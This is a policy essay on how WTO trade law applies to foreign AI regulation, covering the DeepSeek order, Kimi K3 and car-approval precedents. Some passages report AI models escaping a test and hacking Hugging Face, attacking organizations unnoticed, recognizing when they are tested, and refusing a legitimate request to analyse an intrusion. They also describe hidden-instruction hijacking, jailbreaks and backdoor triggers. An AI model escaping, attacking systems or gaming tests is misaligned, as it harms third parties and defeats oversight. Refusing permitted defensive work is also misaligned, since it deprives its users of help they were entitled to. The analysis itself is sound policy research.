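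### Certificates that exist only on paper

A procedure can be an unnecessary obstacle even if the standard behind it is reasonable. In the palm oil case, the WTO panel accepted that the European Union's limit on high-risk biofuel was necessary to protect life and health. But it found that the procedure for certifying palm oil as low-risk breached Article 5.1.2. The procedure's criteria were vague, which had at first made it unusable.

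The European Union had also failed to notify the WTO of its draft rules and the certification procedure, or to give other governments a proper chance to comment. These were separate breaches, and they mattered because a producer who had seen a draft could have warned officials that the procedure would not work.

A government could easily repeat this mistake in an AI law. Suppose it requires local testing of every foreign medical AI system but promises to waive the test for those with "adequate" results from abroad. If it never says what counts as adequate, or which office decides, suppliers will have to take the local test anyway. The waiver would then be a poor defence against a complaint under Article 5.1.2, because the government had already recognized that some suppliers didn't need the test.

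In 2024, the TBT Committee adopted guidelines on conformity assessment that encourage regulators to choose a procedure in proportion to the risk. For a low-risk product, a supplier's own declaration may be enough, while a dangerous one may need independent testing. The committee has also listed ways to accept foreign results. Governments can sign mutual recognition agreements, rely on accreditation, encourage laboratories to recognize each other's work, or accept foreign results without asking for anything in return. The guidelines and the list aren't binding, but a complainant can use them to show that an alternative is practical.

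### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulators of new technology often have to decide before anyone understands the risk well. The WTO's food-safety treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), addresses this directly. It covers risks from food, pests and diseases, so it doesn't apply to chatbots or cars, but some of its ideas could be useful for AI.

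The SPS Agreement has stricter scientific requirements than the TBT Agreement. Under the SPS Agreement, a government must base its measure on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence, unless the measure follows an international standard. Under the TBT Agreement, a government must consider available scientific and technical information when it assesses a risk, but it has no general duty to carry out a formal risk assessment first.

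To make up for this strictness, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows provisional measures. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt one based on the relevant information it has, including what other countries do. It must then seek the information needed for a proper assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. The article protects a measure only if all four conditions are met.

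*Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999) shows how this works for repeat testing. Japan kept out American fruit that might carry the codling moth, a pest that damages apples, unless exporters could show that fumigation killed it. It demanded new tests for each variety of fruit, so success with one kind of apple did not count for another. The United States argued that variety made no difference, and the Appellate Body found too little evidence that it did. Japan could not rely on Article 5.7 either, because it had not tried to find out whether variety mattered and had not reviewed its rule in the about four years since the agreement took effect.

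A rule that every new version of an AI model must repeat every local test looks similar, but the regulator would have a better case than Japan had, because an update can change a model's behaviour. Even new scanner software disrupted the AI in one British breast-screening programme. This is a good reason to test again after changes that could affect the result, but not to repeat a full road trial after a supplier changes the dashboard's colours. A regulator could learn which changes matter by comparing results before and after each update, which is the kind of research Japan neglected.

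WTO panels have also prevented governments from using Article 5.7 just because they were more cautious than their scientists. In *EC – Biotech* (2006), several European countries had banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. The European Union's scientific committees had assessed the crops, so the panel found that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. The countries could not call their bans provisional just because they disagreed with the committees' conclusions.

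### Does this allowance fit new AI risks?

In some ways a provisional rule suits AI well. When a new kind of model appears, nobody may know how well its safeguards work in Swahili or how it behaves when controlling a robot arm. A six-month requirement to test it before wide use would limit the harm while researchers found out. The tests would supply much of the missing information if the government collected and studied the results.

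The conditions would be harder to apply to AI than to fruit, because developers release new models so often that the evidence about the latest one will nearly always be incomplete. A government could therefore try to renew a provisional rule forever, each time pointing to a model that nobody had studied yet. But Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is too thin for an adequate risk assessment, and years of evidence about similar models are still useful when there is some uncertainty about a new version. Four years was too long for apples, and a reasonable time for AI would have to be much shorter, because a rule may be out of date within a year.

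The exception could also be unnecessary. Governments need Article 5.7 because the SPS Agreement otherwise forbids measures without sufficient evidence, but the TBT Agreement has no such ban. The palm oil panel required only a reasonable basis for the European Union's rule. In an emergency, a government may adopt a technical regulation first and notify other countries immediately afterwards. A new exception for AI might therefore give regulators little new freedom, and it could encourage some to treat a lack of evidence as sufficient reason for any rule.

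The duties attached to Article 5.7 would be more useful than the permission it grants. The TBT Agreement already forbids a government to keep a regulation if the circumstances that led to it no longer exist, or if a less restrictive measure can now deal with them, but it sets no date for checking. A government that adopts a local test on limited evidence could write a review date into the rule, along with the question the test is meant to answer. For example, a government might require foreign chatbots to pass a safety test in Swahili because earlier models were less safe in that language. After a year, officials could compare the results with those from laboratories abroad. If the two agreed closely, the government could start accepting the foreign results. If local testers kept finding dangers that others had missed, it would have good evidence for keeping its own test.

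## Does national security settle the question?

A government that bans a foreign chatbot on national security grounds may be able to avoid arguing over whether milder tests would suffice, depending on the provision it relies on. Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement treats national security as a legitimate aim like health or safety, so the necessity test still applies. The security exceptions in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis* give governments much more freedom. They excuse measures that would otherwise breach the agreement, and neither has an opening clause (chapeau) forbidding disguised protection.

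Both exceptions let a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or supplies for armed forces, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". A defence ministry that refuses a rival country's AI could cite military supply as its reason. A ban on the same AI in shops and hospitals would normally need such an emergency to justify it. The TBT Agreement has no such exception, and it is unsettled whether the GATT exception can also excuse a breach of that agreement.

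### Who decides that there is an emergency?

A panel first interpreted these words in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2016 Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus, and had barred some goods from crossing its territory. Russia argued that the exception was self-judging, meaning that only the government using it may decide whether it applies. The United States, a third party to the case, also argued that panels could not review the matter.

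The panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency. It counted armed conflict, open or latent, and a crisis or instability that engulfs a state, but not ordinary political or economic quarrels. In an emergency, the government may choose which essential security interests to protect and judge what is necessary. But it must act in good faith, which means it has to say what those interests are, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the government has to be about those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the test for an emergency and the detour was not too remote from the conflict.

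Plausibility is a low standard, but a measure can fail it. In a 2020 case, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, and it accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it could not see how Saudi security benefited from the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in two sets of disputes. The first concerned tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which the United States linked to worldwide overproduction. The panels found that overproduction was not an emergency comparable in gravity to war. The second concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a label saying "China", which the United States adopted after Beijing imposed a security law on the city. The panel recognized the American concerns but found no breakdown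 or near-breakdown in relations, partly because trade and cooperation had largely continued.

The United States rejects these rulings. It reads "which it considers" as covering the whole exception, so a panel can only record that a government has invoked it. A practical argument for this view is that a panel has no intelligence service and a government may be unable to publish what it knows. But if the view were correct, any government could exempt any tariff by calling it a security measure. The United States appealed the 2022 reports to the idle Appellate Body, so the reports are not binding.

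If the United States barred every company based in China from offering AI to the public, the law would openly conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment wherever that duty applies. Under the panels' test, the government would have to show an emergency in its relations with China. That would be difficult while the two presidents were preparing for their third meeting of the year during a "fragile truce on trade" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A European government would find it much easier to defend a ban on Russian AI during the war in Ukraine.

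A government without an emergency could still argue that a firm's exposure to a hostile state's orders is a legitimate reason to regulate it differently. It would then have to apply the same rule to firms from every country whose government has similar powers and similar reasons to use them, and explain why a narrower ban would not be enough.

### Kimi K3 and the American debate

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several restrictions on Chinese AI that American officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department thought of adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Other officials discussed a security advisory, an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches, and supply-chain rules aimed at open-weight models. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of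 these. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The debate revived on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. American officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on Fable 5's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the officials defended ordinary distillation and open-weight models but described covert, industrial-scale copying as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

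Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 appeared too late to have much influence. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar point about timing and accused Washington of a double standard, in a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Even if the accusation is true, it concerns intellectual property. A copied model is no more dangerous to its users than an original that behaves the same way, and the United States already has a trade commission that can exclude infringing imports.

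American companies disagreed about what to do. A group of 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

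### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and required them to remove any they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

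The order's legal basis is a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Under that law, a federal council reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) describes the supplier's recourse after such an order as limited.

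DHS is mainly concerned about the data officials enter into DeepSeek's chatbot. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems, so an official's question could give those services useful intelligence. DHS also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies can request an exception within 60 days if they give compelling reasons and describe other safeguards. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended four weeks before DHS published it.

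The United States probably doesn't need a security exception to defend this order, because the main non-discrimination rules don't cover government purchases and China has not joined the procurement agreement. A similar ban that applied to private hospitals would be much harder to defend.

*China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The Commerce Ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against substantive harm. On 16 November the United States added rules against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. These rules restrict what Chinese developers can obtain, so they do not check the models that Americans already use.

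### What the government's own tests found

Most of the official evidence on Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In a simulated environment, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

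Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested no foreign models except DeepSeek's, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI found no malicious behaviour or theft of data, and that it left out older American models, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. The first objection is fair but limited, because an agent that strangers can easily hijack is dangerous even if its developer meant no harm. The second matters for judging whether Chinese developers are unusually careless, but a buyer choosing a model in 2025 needed to know how the available models compared.

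According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models, not DeepSeek's own service. Its results therefore provide no evidence about where the app sends users' data, which was the main reason for the DHS order. On data transfers, DHS cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional report and a private company's study of the app.

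CAISI (2026) later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that were not public, and chose them before it saw the results. To combine them, it treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

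DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's published scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that K3 cut the gap to three to five months.

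A lag of this kind is a commercial weakness, and it makes a model less useful to attackers. For example, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

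K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the test tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't show how much help an ordinary user could get from each model. The scores are also preliminary because K3's overall rating came from a single benchmark.

CAISI's findings on safeguards and censorship vary too much for regulators to rely on a model's country of origin. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. In a separate CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

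### Europe's "high-risk suppliers"

The European Union is considering a broader rule based on origin. Its proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let it designate "countries posing cybersecurity concerns", partly on "non-technical" grounds, and restrict "high-risk suppliers" from those countries in 18 sectors. According to China's account in Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, these suppliers could not maintain or repair certain equipment, and European companies that use them could face limits on sending key data to the designated countries or having it processed there. The proposal covers information technology generally, so it would affect AI companies only where it covers their products.

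China raised the proposal at the WTO in May 2026 and again in the services council in June. It called the measures disguised industrial protection and argued that they would break the European Union's promises on data processing, software and other services. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that China also considered the use of the security exception insufficiently justified. A study by a Chinese business chamber and the accounting firm KPMG estimated that replacing Chinese suppliers would cost €367.8 billion over five years. The chamber represents companies that would lose sales, and even an accurate estimate would not show how much replacing the suppliers would improve security.

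China's objection to "non-technical" grounds goes too far, because a state's legal power over a supplier is a real risk that no test of a router or chatbot can measure. But "non-technical" could also cover a diplomatic grievance. The proposal would be easier to defend if its criteria named the powers that matter, such as secret orders to hand over data, and officials applied them to friendly countries too. The European Union has argued that panels may review the security exception, so it would struggle to claim that it alone can judge its own use of the exception.

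### Why origin might matter even if a model passes every test

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written for Just Security by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, sets out the case for rules based on origin. The main precedent is the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects, and Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. The department therefore considered the risk unacceptable however well the software worked. It used similar reasoning when it restricted Chinese connected-car technology in 2025.

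An honest supplier may have no way to refuse such an order, so its good record is only partly reassuring. Updates can also quickly make a test out of date. DeepSeek released a new version of its V4.1 Flash model days before DHS published its order. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could also give some users a different version from the one the testers saw.

Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. Suppose a hidden phrase makes a model write insecure code, and one prompt in a million contains it. A laboratory that tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of finding it:

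1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

A clean result should therefore hardly change the regulator's mind. If the regulator initially thought that a supplier under a hostile government was 100 times as likely as other suppliers to have planted such a phrase, it should still think so after both kinds of supplier pass the test. The supplier's origin is useful evidence here because the test is so weak.

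Some evidence suggests that such conditional behaviour exists, but not that anyone planted it. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, found that Kimi K3 almost always recognized when it was being tested, even where it showed no misconduct. American developers have reported test awareness in their models too, so the finding is a reason to improve the tests for every model.

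### The case for testing every capable model alike

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before it enters the American market. A regulator could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a fault. Foreign developers would have little reason to complain of discrimination. China already requires public chatbots to get its approval.

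Recent accidents support this approach. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had attacked the systems of three organizations. Neither company noticed at the time. A rule that covered only Chinese models would not have applied to either case. Hugging Face first asked an American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived it of a tool that helped its defence.

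After a model passes common tests, a government could still give its supplier secret orders, and a regulator cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The two Just Security articles agree on more than their titles suggest. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also calls for common standards and describes any model that meets them as safe, wherever it comes from. But it recommends Kaspersky-style bans on particular developers, regardless of how well their models perform. The articles disagree about whether a supplier can ever earn access by passing a test.

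The answer depends on what control the supplier keeps over the product. Tests that apply equally to foreign and domestic products are better for assessing a model's abilities and ordinary behaviour, because those hazards don't depend on where the supplier is based. Origin becomes relevant if the supplier can still read users' data or change the system, and if a failure would be serious enough that a foreign government might want to cause one.

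### Open weights on the user's own servers

A user who downloads a model's weights and runs them on a private server removes much of the supplier's power. The weights cannot send anything to their creator unless other software gives them a connection.

| Concern | The supplier runs the model | The user runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's government demands users' data | The supplier can hand over what it holds | The supplier has no data to hand over, unless connected software sends it some |
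| The model changes after testing | The supplier can change it at any time | It changes only if the user alters or replaces it |
| The supplier withdraws the service | Users lose access | The user keeps a working copy |
| Safeguards are weak | The supplier can strengthen them | The user can add filters, but anyone with a copy can remove safeguards |
| Training has left political bias or hidden flaws | They remain | They remain, but researchers can study a fixed copy |

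Many firms still refuse to use Chinese models even on their own machines, according to Lambert, whom Willison quotes. They worry that a model could insert a back door into the code it writes, and nobody can rule that out without the training data. The same is true of American and European models whose developers keep their training data secret, although a buyer may have less reason to suspect those developers.

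The arrangement is also less independent of Moonshot if an American cloud company runs the model for others. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Customers may never see that agreement, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether it gives Moonshot any access or control.

The DHS order mostly ignores these differences. It treats a product built on downloaded DeepSeek weights much like the company's own app, though its main argument, about servers in China, applies only to the app. An agency that runs the model on an isolated server could cite the isolation when requesting an exception, but it would also need a compelling reason to use DeepSeek at all.

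For government networks, this caution does little harm if agencies have good alternatives. The same rule would be hard to justify under a necessity test if it applied to the whole market. A complaining government could propose a less trade-restrictive alternative, such as banning the hosted service but allowing tested weights on servers the supplier cannot reach, with stricter limits for power stations and weapons. The importing government would then have to explain what danger remained when, for example, a shop used an isolated Chinese model to translate its product descriptions.

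## What does car regulation teach about repeat testing?

Governments have argued for decades about whether a car that passed safety tests in one country should have to repeat them in another. The arguments resemble those over foreign AI, but cars have a longer record to learn from.

### Two ways to let a car onto the road

Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a government agency approves each type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. The agency checks a sample car against shared UN regulations on brakes, lights and so on, and the other countries that apply those regulations accept the result. The agreement has 62 parties, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU countries. It allowed the EU to replace more than 50 of its own directives with UN regulations, according to the European Commission (2025).

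The United States relies on self-certification, which means the manufacturer declares that its car meets federal safety standards and no agency has to approve it before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, and can order a recall if it finds a fault. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate UN agreement of 1998, whose members write common rules but don't have to accept each other's approvals.

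A car that is legal to sell under American rules can be illegal to sell under UN rules, and vice versa. American rules allow red rear turn signals, but UN rules require amber ones. American rules also require side marker lamps, which many European cars lack, and a crash test with unbelted dummies. UN rules include a test of how badly a car's front end injures pedestrians, which American rules have long lacked. Some of these differences affect safety a little. A 2009 American government study estimated that amber signals cut a turning car's chance of being hit from behind by another car by about 5%.

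Redesigning a car for a second set of rules costs the same no matter how many cars the company sells. During the transatlantic trade talks of the 2010s, American carmakers cited a model that needed 100 different parts and $42 million of extra development for Europe. That cost would be $840 per car if the company sold 50,000 there, but $21,000 per car if it sold only 2,000. At 2,000, the company would probably not sell the model in Europe at all.

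Government approval before sale can miss problems. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in Europe and the United States because their software detected the tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring exhaust on American roads, and Europe later added emissions tests on public roads. AI regulators have a similar problem with models that detect when they're being tested.

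### Which system produces safer cars?

In the 2010s, carmakers who hoped to show that the two sets of rules were equivalent commissioned a study from researchers at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden. The researchers estimated how often a crash kills or seriously injures someone in a car built to each set of rules, then applied both estimates to the same mix of crashes. For American crashes, they found:

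| Type of crash | Risk in cars built to US rules | Risk in cars built to EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Front or side impact | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Rollover | 7.1% | 12.8% |

The European cars did better in the common kinds of crash and the American cars did better in rollovers, perhaps partly because American rules include a test of roof strength. Which car is safer overall therefore depends on the share of crashes that are rollovers, r. The two are equally safe when

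3.5(1 − r) + 7.1r = 2.3(1 − r) + 12.8r

which gives r ≈ 17%. Below that share the European cars are safer, and above it the American ones are. This is the same effect as covariate shift in AI, in which a system's overall error rate changes with the mix of cases. The estimates are uncertain, because the researchers had to combine crash records that the two sides collect differently. But they give little support to the claim that the rules are equivalent, and some support to a country that accepts most foreign tests and adds the one or two that its own crashes call for.

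### American complaints about South Korea and Japan

In 1997 the United States named South Korea's treatment of imported cars as a priority for possible trade retaliation. In a settlement the next year, Korea promised to adopt self-certification. This system let manufacturers check their own cars but left the standards unchanged, so American companies still had to alter their cars to meet Korean rules.

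From 2012, the free trade agreement between the two countries let each manufacturer sell in South Korea up to 25,000 American-built cars a year that met American safety standards instead of Korean ones. A revision agreed in 2018 raised the quota to 50,000, although no American carmaker was then using even half of the old quota. In November 2025 South Korea agreed to abolish the limit.

A quota is a strange safety rule, because cars above the 50,000 limit are no more dangerous than cars below it. A quota does limit the total harm if the foreign standard turns out to be worse. But a regulator who wanted to learn whether that standard was worse would compare the injury records of cars built to each standard and then change the rule, rather than let trade negotiators set the quota.

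Japan has charged no tariff on cars since 1978, so American complaints have focused on its certification rules and dealerships. Japan has a simplified procedure for cars imported in small numbers, and in 2013 it raised the limit from 2,000 to 5,000 a year for each type. In 2018 President Trump claimed that Japanese inspectors dropped a bowling ball on a car's bonnet and rejected the car if the bonnet dented. The real test fires a model human head at the bonnet, and a bonnet that gives way is more likely to pass because it absorbs the blow.

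Under the trade deal of September 2025, Japan agreed to accept American-built cars certified to American standards without further tests. Toyota, among the first companies to plan to use the change, announced in December 2025 that it would import three models from its American factories starting in 2026. A car built in Canada and certified to the same American standards does not qualify. If those standards are good enough for Japanese roads, excluding the Canadian car seems to serve no safety purpose, and Canada could object on that ground under most-favoured-nation treatment.

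The deal with the European Union is vaguer. In a joint statement of August 2025, the two sides said they intended to recognize each other's car standards. The statement did not itself change the law on approvals.

### Could recognition cost lives?

Road safety groups object that Europe would admit cars built to weaker rules. The EU has required automatic braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists in new models since July 2024 and in every new car sold since July 2026. The American rule on automatic braking, adopted in 2024, gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

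The often-quoted comparison of death rates is weak evidence for this objection. Americans are more than twice as likely as Europeans to die on the road, but they also drive further, and the countries differ in speeds, seat-belt use and road design. Evidence about particular vehicle designs is stronger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes. It found that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with low, sloping fronts.

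That study concerns the risk to people outside the car. A buyer may accept a foreign crash rating for their family's protection, but pedestrians don't choose the cars that might hit them. Europe therefore has a good reason to keep its pedestrian test even if it accepts American results on seat belts. A blanket deal obscures that choice, which officials would have to make for each test if the deal listed the ones it accepts.

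### UN rules for cars that drive themselves

Local conditions matter more for a driverless car than for an ordinary one, because an ordinary car has a human driver who adapts to unfamiliar roads and customs. A driverless system has to adapt by itself, and some do so badly in new cities.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. It passed identical requirements under both agreements, with support from the United States, China, the EU and Japan (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under the 1958 agreement, governments have six months to object, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). More than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, would have to object to stop the regulation. UN officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, though any party can decline to apply it.

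The 1998 agreement has the same technical content but doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into its own law, and that a country that can't must tell the forum why. American approval would therefore not allow a car to be sold in Europe even if the American and European tests were identical. But an American company can apply to an approval agency in a country that belongs to the 1958 agreement.

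The central requirement of the UN regulation on automated driving is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, says this evidence combines simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, record data in the car, and report safety incidents after launch.

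| Evidence | What it is good for | Does it have to be local? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Showing which hazards the maker considered | No, but it must cover local traffic law |
| Simulation | Rare and dangerous situations | No, if it uses local maps and rules |
| Track tests | Repeating one situation exactly | Rarely |
| Public-road tests | Real signs, weather and driving customs | Yes, at least in part |
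| Monitoring in use | Rare faults and the effects of updates | Yes, wherever the cars operate |

Road tests alone could never show that a system is safe enough. Suppose it causes no deaths at all during testing. To be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than r per mile, it has to drive

n = −ln(0.05) / r

miles. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, did this calculation in 2016. It gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A country that demanded this on its own roads would never admit anyone. But a trial of 10,000 miles would probably reveal a system that misread a local sign once every 1,000 miles, and that is the kind of fault a local trial should look for. The rare faults have to come out of monitoring, ideally with every country's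 reports in one place.

The rules also leave room for some local checks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes proposed guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers would contact the authorities wherever they intend to sell or operate, and would need their approval revised or extended if they later enter another country. A separate proposal listed on the site asks manufacturers to account for "national specificities" when they explain what a competent and careful driver would do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an annex of the draft lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians, which should help with local hazards such as kangaroos.

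Governments also keep control over how vehicles are used after approval. The EU's rules on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, let member states regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. The working group behind the UN rules has listed a review of the recognition provisions as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the balance between shared approval and local control may change.

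Some local differences are matters of value that no test can settle. Liu and Lin use the example of a runaway vehicle that must hit someone, and note that people may disagree about it even within one community. In a large online experiment, people in East Asia were less inclined to spare the young over the old than people in Europe and North America. But such dilemmas are rare on the road, and a country's public opinion is not the same as its law. A government that cares how cars handle these cases should write a rule that every manufacturer can follow, wherever it tests its cars.

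### How Tesla's system reached Europe

Tesla's supervised driving system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver remains responsible. It falls under an earlier regulation on driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), rather than the new UN rules. The regulation combines audits, track tests, public-road tests and monitoring in use. The approval agency chooses the road route, the time of day and the conditions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one particular drive. According to the original text, a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and the regulation relies on the driver to make up for it.

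Where a new technology doesn't fit existing rules, EU law lets one member state approve it provisionally and the others accept that approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system this way in 2026. By early October seven other countries had granted national approvals, according to *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026). Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of 55% of member states (15 of the 27), containing 65% of the population. In late November Tesla had 12 of the 15 states it needed, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The next vote may take place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.

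ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors could admit Tesla's system "on the back of a single national approval". Ordinary car approvals also rest on one agency's work, so this alone is not a fault. But in ordinary approvals, the agency applies tests that every country agreed to beforehand. Exemptions cover features that have no agreed test, so the other countries have to trust the first agency's judgement as well as its measurements.

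They need to see its evidence to do that. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep its European safety file sealed. The company may have trade secrets to protect, but regulators could read the file in confidence. The sleeping drivers matter to the approval too, because the system's safety depends on drivers supervising it. The UN regulation states that a monitor that checks for physical signs of inattention can't directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering.

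Tesla also pressed the Dutch agency to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails described in Fred Lambert's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026). Reviews in all 27 countries at that price would cost nearly €10 million. A single review avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also makes that review more important. A manufacturer can choose which agency to approach, and agencies that charge fees may not want to seem the strictest. Partly for this reason, the EU gave its Commission the power to test cars and fine manufacturers itself after the diesel scandal.

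The reviews did lead to changes. In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to cap how far its system may exceed speed limits at 10%, down from 50%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also offered to drop the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Neither change required Tesla to retrain the system on European roads.

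South Korea admitted the same system through its trade agreement with the United States, which exempts American-built cars from Korean standards. Tesla launched the system there on those cars in November 2025. Owners of Tesla's most popular models in Korea could not use it, because those cars are built in Shanghai. Both groups drove on the same roads in the same traffic, so the difference had nothing to do with how well the software handled Korean conditions.

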